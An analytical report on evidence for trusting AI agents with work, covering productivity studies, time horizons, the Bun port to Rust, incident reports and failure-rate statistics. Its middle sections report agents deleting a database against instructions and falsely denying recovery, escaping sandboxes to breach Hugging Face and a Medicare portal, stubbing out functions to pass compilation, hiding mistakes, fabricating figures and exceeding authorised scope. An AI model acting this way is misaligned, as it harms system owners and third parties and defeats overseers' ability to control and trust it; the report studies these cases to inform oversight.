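Users who let an agent run commands may still decide what it builds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Andon Labs' agents also had to decide what their businesses should sell, and they chose badly. Software's better record may come partly from people keeping the decisions that are hardest for agents.

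Results also depend on the user's expertise. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session had succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise in 28% to 33%. Even novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions. But Anthropic did not observe what happened to the code afterwards, so a session could count as a success even if the program failed a week later.

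### Effects on output

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks. Dubach recounts that developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how today's agents affect speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

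Later studies used activity records instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

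AI may not have caused all of that increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising over the following months.

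Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference may help explain METR's result, since the developers it studied worked on mature projects. An agent's record on new code is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle a company's oldest systems, which may also be the ones where a failure would do the most harm.

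The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target based on pull requests. The number of new features per developer rose slightly more than the number of pull requests overall. But longer changes are not necessarily more useful, and He and colleagues had no measure of the code's value. They regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

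In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when such tools were less common. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently on an assigned task.

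| Measure of activity | Level after adoption, where 1 means no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing a finished version. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks in the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

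A simplified version of their model shows how much human review can limit output. A release needs code (*C*) and human review (*H*), weighted equally. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output is (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), and all three quantities start at 1. If AI doubles the code while review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

A company could get past this limit by letting agents release code without human review, but the output figures don't show whether that would be safe or whether the extra software is useful. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

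### Defects, review and maintenance

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality at the company they studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature.

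These results are reassuring about obvious faults, but they wouldn't reflect a security hole that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change in two years. AI use was not randomly assigned, and developers may have used it for safer work. Rates can also hide a rise in the total number of faults. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, so each change was less likely to be reverted, but the company had more reverts in total.

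At the same time, people were reviewing less of the code.

| Share of pull requests at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The merge rate is therefore weak evidence of quality, because reviewers may have been less strict in 2026 than in 2024. If reverts stay rare over several years, that will be better evidence that the company could safely reduce human review.

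*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

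The review rate was much lower for contributors the study calls "fleet operators". It fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout the period. But this group's rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and other developers.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that the open-source projects it studied closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. The projects approved these requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. For pull requests made without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

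Fast approval can also reflect easier tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, and suggested that the agents' changes may have been narrower. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found instead that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

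Evidence on maintenance is mixed. Several studies reviewed by He and colleagues found long-term problems. In open-source projects, the coding tool Cursor temporarily sped up development but made the code more complex in the long term. Other researchers found that AI-written code added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and that developers rewrote agents' code more often than other code. Another study found that the extra output left more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

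A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found no evidence that code people had written with AI's help was harder for other developers to extend. An experiment can isolate the effect of AI better than a comparison of existing projects, since projects that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways. But code that a person wrote with AI's help may be easier to maintain than code that an agent wrote alone, so the result may not apply to the most heavily automated projects.

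### How long a task an agent can complete

Field studies cover only the tasks that people chose to give to AI. To find out how difficult a task AI can handle, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It plots each model's success rate against the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. Task length means the time people need, regardless of how long the model takes.

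METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can't be left alone with two days' work, because it would fail half the time. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are much shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. Suppose this model's odds of success (successes per failure) double whenever the task is half as long. Its odds are one to one at 16 hours, so they reach four to one, an 80% success rate, at four hours.

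| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | about 1 minute |

The assumption about odds is illustrative and does not come from METR's measurements. If success declined more gradually with task length, the 99% horizon would be even shorter. Either way, a role that needs 99% reliability requires much shorter tasks than the headline figure, or someone to catch the failures. Even 99% can be too low. A shop could tolerate an agent that settles 200 refunds a day and gets an average of two wrong, but no company could accept one deleted database in every hundred maintenance jobs.

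Anthropic's study of autonomy concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. METR's figures don't show that these users are too cautious. If an agent's 50% horizon is many hours, someone who stops it after one hour may want it to succeed more than half the time.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks in a set, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. The method also needs tasks with a clear standard of success, which much of a manager's work lacks.

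Benchmark scores can mislead in other ways. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, and a model gets credit for a problem if its code passes the accompanying tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so the score may be too high or too low.

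Even a sound test measures only part of what a project needs. He and colleagues review research in which projects accepted pull requests from agents less often than those from people. Maintainers may reject code that passes every test because it duplicates existing code or makes the program harder to understand.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The strongest case for delegating a large software job is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in this work caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust automatically rejects many of these mistakes.

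In May 2026, Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the main account of the project. Sumner is an interested party, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another made corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents were working.

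The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents sorted and fixed. They then corrected the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million checks on each major operating system.

Sumner had to intervene. Early on, the agents ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. When he asked them to make the code compile, they did so partly by replacing some functions with empty stand-ins, which defeated the purpose of the request. Each time, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

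Sumner merged the new version on 14 May after it passed the full set of tests on all six platforms. This was formally an approval, the second of the four grades of authority. He read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real faults, but nobody could read more than a million added lines in that time, so his approval rested mainly on the tests and the process.

The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, though nobody tested that estimate.

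Bun's tests made the translation possible. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the agents could run the same tests on the new version. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, called this a crucial factor. The tests and the compiler also provided checks that did not depend on Claude's judgement. This mattered because the agents that translated and reviewed Bun could share blind spots, as the two agents in Project Vend did.

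Some faults still got through. By 8 July Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one) and had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, counting only faults found within eight weeks.

Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a type of check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked in the debugging version but failed in the one meant for users. Another fault came from a placeholder number that an agent had put in and nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

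The port also improved Bun. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test that built a project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Prisma, which sells database tools, had found that the Zig version could stop handling database queries after a server paused and restarted. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled this correctly. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

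Later defects are harder to attribute. In *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs*, kt3k (2026) lists 36 security problems that Bun's developers fixed in the week of the merge, but does not say whether they came from the port or the old code. A later list by kt3k (2026) includes a fault that could expose data beyond the requested part of a file, and a crash caused by using memory that the program had already released, an error Rust should help prevent. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the language's protections.

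*Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the first update after the stable Rust release, fixed 202 issues. That number doesn't measure the agents' mistakes, because the stable release also added many features, as Bun explains in its announcement. Measuring the port's long-term defect rate would require tracing each fault to the change that introduced it.

Bun's agents had a working program to copy, tests that showed whether the copy behaved correctly, and an old version that users could keep using until the new one was ready. An agent that designs a new product lacks at least the program to copy, and an agent that runs a shop lacks all three. The port is therefore good evidence for letting agents translate large, well-tested programs, but much weaker evidence for letting them decide what a company should build or sell.

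## Incidents and what they show about trust

Studies of AI-written code cover thousands of changes, most of which caused no trouble, while an incident report describes one case that went wrong. The report can show that a type of failure is possible, how much damage it did and how people responded, but not how often such failures happen, because people don't write incident reports when an agent updates a database correctly.

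Reports about AI agents almost always leave out the denominator, which is the number of times agents attempted the same kind of job. A news story about an agent deleting a company's customer records would read the same whether agents had done that kind of job a thousand times that year or ten million times, but the risk per job would be ten thousand times higher in the first case.

One case can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It can also show who noticed the failure and whether they told the people affected. Both matter a lot for trust, and no benchmark measures them.

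### Two precedents from ordinary software

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in its software. According to the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, Knight had left a defective, unused function in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. After Knight installed new code incorrectly, some orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the program sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders.

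That is about 1,500 orders a second and a loss of roughly $10 million a minute. A trader working by hand could not have made the mistake on that scale. Knight also had a warning, because its system sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A firm that lets software act before anyone reviews its work needs to know how much the software can lose before the review.

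The British Post Office's Horizon system kept the accounts of local branches, and over many years its faults made money appear to be missing. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. About 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. A public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 59 people contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves, according to BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

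Sir Wyn Williams, who led the inquiry, found that some senior people at the Post Office knew the older version of Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

Horizon's bugs led to court cases only because people treated the software's figures as better evidence than the word of the accused. The same could happen with an AI agent that keeps a company's books or records employees' lateness, and an agent can also write a fluent explanation of its figures. An employee who disputes the figures needs access to the underlying records and to someone with the authority to overrule the agent.

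### A deleted database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent was made by Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language requests. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and described it in public posts. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from those that customers depend on.

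The lasting damage was therefore small, and the remedy was standard. Many software firms already kept new employees from touching live data while experimenting. The agent's false statement about recovery is more troubling, because an owner who believed it might have given up on the data.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had set the agents difficult cybersecurity problems to measure what its models could do, and had tried to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and shared what they learned on an improvised message board.

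By 4 July, the agents had overloaded an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages and put it out of action. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test problems got into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

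Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected the agents to the attack the next day. But in late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. As with Knight's emails, the warning did not lead the right people to act.

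The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many already had the answer their test asked for, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI also found that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

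Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how a customer's agent would behave, but it shows that models can work around technical barriers and that a leading developer can fail to notice for weeks.

### The Medicare portal

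Because of the intrusion, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier case. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent asked to research medical spending tried to get statistics from a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got in anyway and retrieved non-public files.

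The harm was modest. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The way people learned of the breach caused more anger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents the government released on 23 November.

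| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

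Services Australia therefore learned of the breach 12 weeks after it happened, and about a month after OpenAI did. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

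Anyone who trusts an agent also has to trust the company that runs it, as Lee and See argued about automation in general. The Medicare case is little evidence of how often agents break into websites, but it shows how one developer behaved when it had bad news about its product that nobody else could see.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI's review had covered "billions" of test and training runs. If "billions" means only two billion, that is about one notified organisation for every 20 million runs.

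This calculation is close to useless. Many of the runs may have had no way to reach an outside organisation, so they are weak evidence of how an agent with that access would behave. Several runs may have affected the same organisation. The search was also unfinished. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* describes a review of roughly 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI expected to take months. An agent that pays a company's suppliers also does different work, under different safeguards, from a model in training.

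The number of failures is as uncertain as the number of attempts. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar cases involving the country's government websites. There may have been none, or nobody may have searched as thoroughly as OpenAI. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, so it was likely to find cases that a less thorough company would miss. Judging developers by how many incidents they report would therefore penalise those that search hardest.

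Incident reports will probably also become more frequent as disclosure improves. In September OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for releasing others. It said it would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that needed a closer look within 12, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The company warned that the six cases did not show how often its models misbehave.

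One of the six did include a rate. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries of its progress so that it could continue long tasks. In roughly 2% of them, it left instructions to hide mistakes or invent missing data. The share was much smaller for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could calculate this because it had a defined set of summaries to search. The figure doesn't show how often users received false information, but unlike a list of anecdotes, it allows a comparison between the two models.

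### Competence and authorised scope

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing demanding work without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek article based on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe.

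Headlines were more alarming than Jain's own description of the model. Gangwar (2026) summarises the same findings under the title *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Neither Rai nor Reporter.gr gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

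An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions it has permission to take, and staying within it is a separate requirement from competence. Suppose a shop allows its agent to make payments of up to $200, and a customer is owed $300. The agent could ask an employee to approve the refund, or it could send two payments of $150. Splitting the payment is faster and would pass a test that checked only whether the customer received the money. But the owner agreed to delegate refunds because of the $200 limit, which no longer restricts the cost of a mistake if the agent can split payments.

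Real scope violations can be just as mundane. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had worked out an answer to a question about the sizes of lakes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet to cite it, without telling the user. Another model, asked for a company's earnings figures, used an access key that someone had left exposed online. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

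In each case the agent met an obstacle and got around it. The same persistence makes an agent useful, so training that rewards finished work can also encourage agents to exceed their limits. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", where it stops too readily when work becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to laziness. A more competent agent may therefore exceed its authority more often, so a higher score on difficult tasks doesn't show that a company can safely give the agent more freedom.

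In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of integrity in an agent with plenty of ability. An owner can respond by choosing agents that respect limits, or by having another system enforce the limits. The shop's payment system could add up all payments to the same customer and refuse the second $150. External enforcement is more dependable for a known risk like this one. But the Hugging Face agents got past restrictions that OpenAI thought would hold, and nobody can program a limit for every action an owner would object to.

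### Whether incidents changed opinion or behaviour

To find out whether an incident changed public opinion, a pollster would need to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and after it. The available polls don't fit that design well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a JWS Research survey from August, before the Medicare announcement, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. That survey would be a good baseline if JWS repeated the question.

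In Rutgers' second survey, Americans' overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest was the same as in late 2024. The Replit incident happened between the two surveys and did not visibly reduce that confidence. The second survey began before the Hugging Face attack, so many respondents may have answered before hearing of it.

The change among firms is clearer. The sharp fall Plumb described in the share of organisations open to releasing agents' changes without human review came between July and August. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the fall could be a response to the incident. But two monthly readings can't establish a cause, and some of the fall may have come from differences in who answered.

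OpenAI's changes to its own practices are easier to trace to the incidents. In August it tightened permissions and network access across its research systems and paused the largest of its planned training runs that reward models for completing tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI returned one model to use with a monitor that can pause long sessions so the user can review what happened and decide whether the model should continue. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the misconduct. This is encouraging, though OpenAI chose the situations and already knew what to look for.

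Developers have mostly kept their agents and added more controls. Replit did this after the deletion, and Claude Code's automatic check is another example. This may be the right response if the controls work. It also means that continued use of agents is only weak evidence that users consider the incidents unimportant.

The Medicare case has had political effects in Australia. The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site. In October the leaders of the parliamentary inquiry recommended independent safety audits of leading AI companies and prompt reporting of incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. By December the government was preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. Compulsory reporting would produce a more complete count of failures, but calculating a failure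 rate would also require companies to report how much work their agents did.

### The comparison with human staff

A common and correct reply to these incidents is that people also delete databases, cause outages and commit fraud. The losses can be far larger than those in the agent cases. Knight's staff, for example, installed the faulty code. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, including one at the telephone company Optus that affected 9.5 million customers and one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the information of around 12.9 million people. The Medicare agent exposed no patient's records, as far as OpenAI could tell.

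An agent doing office work should be compared with an employee doing the same job, not with those breaches. The Medicare agent was doing a research assistant's job, and very few research assistants would break into a government website because it denied them access to a statistic. An agent could make fewer ordinary mistakes than an employee and still do things that hardly any employee would consider. It can also repeat a mistake quickly, and many firms may use copies of the same model, so a fault that would be limited to one employee can appear in thousands of places at once.

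A fair comparison would give people and agents the same kind of task with the same permissions, count every attempt and record the cost of each failure. The invented figures below are for a company that lets both its staff and an agent change its software.

| In one month | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Outages | 2 | 5 |
| Outages per 10,000 changes | 4 | 1 |
| Average cost of an outage | $10,000 | $60,000 |
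| Cost of outages per 10,000 changes | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The agent caused more outages in total, but only a quarter as many per change. It does worse when the company includes the cost of each outage, though a cap on the damage from one change could reverse that result. With so few outages, next month's figures could also look quite different.

The company would have to search equally hard for failures by employees and by agents. People may hide their mistakes, and an agent may write a false report of its work, so auditors would need to examine a random sample of changes by each without knowing who had made them. They would also have to record cases where a person or an agent exceeded their permissions but did no damage, since an employee who used someone else's password to finish a task would be in trouble even if the task went well. Companies already keep most of the necessary records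 for software changes. No such comparison was made for any of the incidents described here, so they aren't enough to determine whether agents are more dangerous than the people they would replace.

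## How long a track record would have to be

A company can learn its agent's failure rate by counting how often the agent succeeds and fails, but not from incident reports. The number of cases it needs before it stops checking each decision depends mostly on how much damage a failure would do.

### When unchecked delegation pays

Let *b* be the average benefit per decision of letting the agent act without a check. For a refund, this might be the employee time the shop saves. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is a failure and *L* the loss from a failure. The average loss per decision is then *pL*, so delegation is worthwhile if *b* > *pL*. This means the company can accept a failure rate only if it is below *b*/*L*.

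Suppose the kitchen shop saves $5 each time its agent settles a refund alone, and that wrongly refunding its most expensive oven would cost $2,000. To be cautious, the shop assumes that every failure costs that much. The agent then saves money overall only if it fails in fewer than 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If the payment system blocks any refund above $200, the limit rises to 2.5%, or one in 40.

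This calculation assumes that employees make no mistakes. If they do, *p* should include only the agent's extra failures. The calculation also treats a large loss as no worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount. That is wrong for a loss that would bankrupt the shop, because no average saving would compensate the owner, so the shop needs to cap its losses no matter how rarely the agent fails.

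### Counting failure-free cases

If an agent fails with probability *p* and each case is independent of the others, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure. The shop wants a run so long that an agent at the acceptable limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p*, this is roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

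| Largest possible loss | Acceptable failure rate | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | below 0.25% | 1,197 |
| $200 | below 2.5% | 119 |

At 20 refunds a day, the shop would need two months to collect 1,197 cases and six days to collect 119. The acceptable failure rate is *b*/*L*, so the agent needs a record of roughly 3*L*/*b* cases, and halving the possible loss halves that number.

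Statisticians call this 95% confidence, which means that an agent that is not good enough would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that an agent with a clean record has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents on the market fail at exactly the limit and ten never fail. Four or five of the 90 would pass along with the ten, so nearly a third of the agents that passed would be bad.

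The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds is two and a half times better than the shop requires, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 1,197 refunds without a failure. The shop could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would need about 1,900 cases, or about 2,500 if it tolerated two. It should not start a new count after each failure, because with enough attempts even a bad agent would eventually pass.

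### A chief executive's decisions

A chief executive might make 20 major decisions a year, such as buying another company or closing a factory. To show a failure rate below 5%, an AI system in this job would need 59 decisions in a row without a failure, which would take about three years. To show a rate below 1%, it would need 299 in a row, which would take about fifteen years.

A 5% failure rate is acceptable only if a failure costs less than 20 times the average benefit of a decision. For a 1% rate, the limit is 100 times. Some decisions can destroy a company, so even a fifteen-year track record might be too short.

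These periods also leave out the wait for results. If it takes four years to tell whether an acquisition worked, the company won't know the outcome of a decision made in year three until year seven. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as failures, since luck affects outcomes too. And the formula treats the 59 decisions as similar, which major decisions rarely are.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

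Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before failing once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 114 years.

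Developers can also fix each fault they find and predict how reliable the program will become, but reaching the target may still take too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs. In one, fixing six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

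In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

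They also calculated that someone with no other information should expect a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure to have only an even chance of running another *t* hours without one. If a firm's agent has worked perfectly for six months, the chance that it will work perfectly for the next six is therefore 50%, based on that record alone.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that people can test much faster than real time. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their billion-to-one target would take only 16 days. A shop can likewise test a refund agent on 1,197 old cases in an afternoon, although an employee still has to establish the right answer for each.

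A company can also ask an agent to make hundreds of past strategic decisions in an afternoon, but it can't observe what would have happened if it had followed the agent's advice. A simulation such as Vending-Bench is a poor substitute for observing real outcomes.

### The same calculation for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

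Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. A smaller improvement would require even more driving to distinguish from luck.

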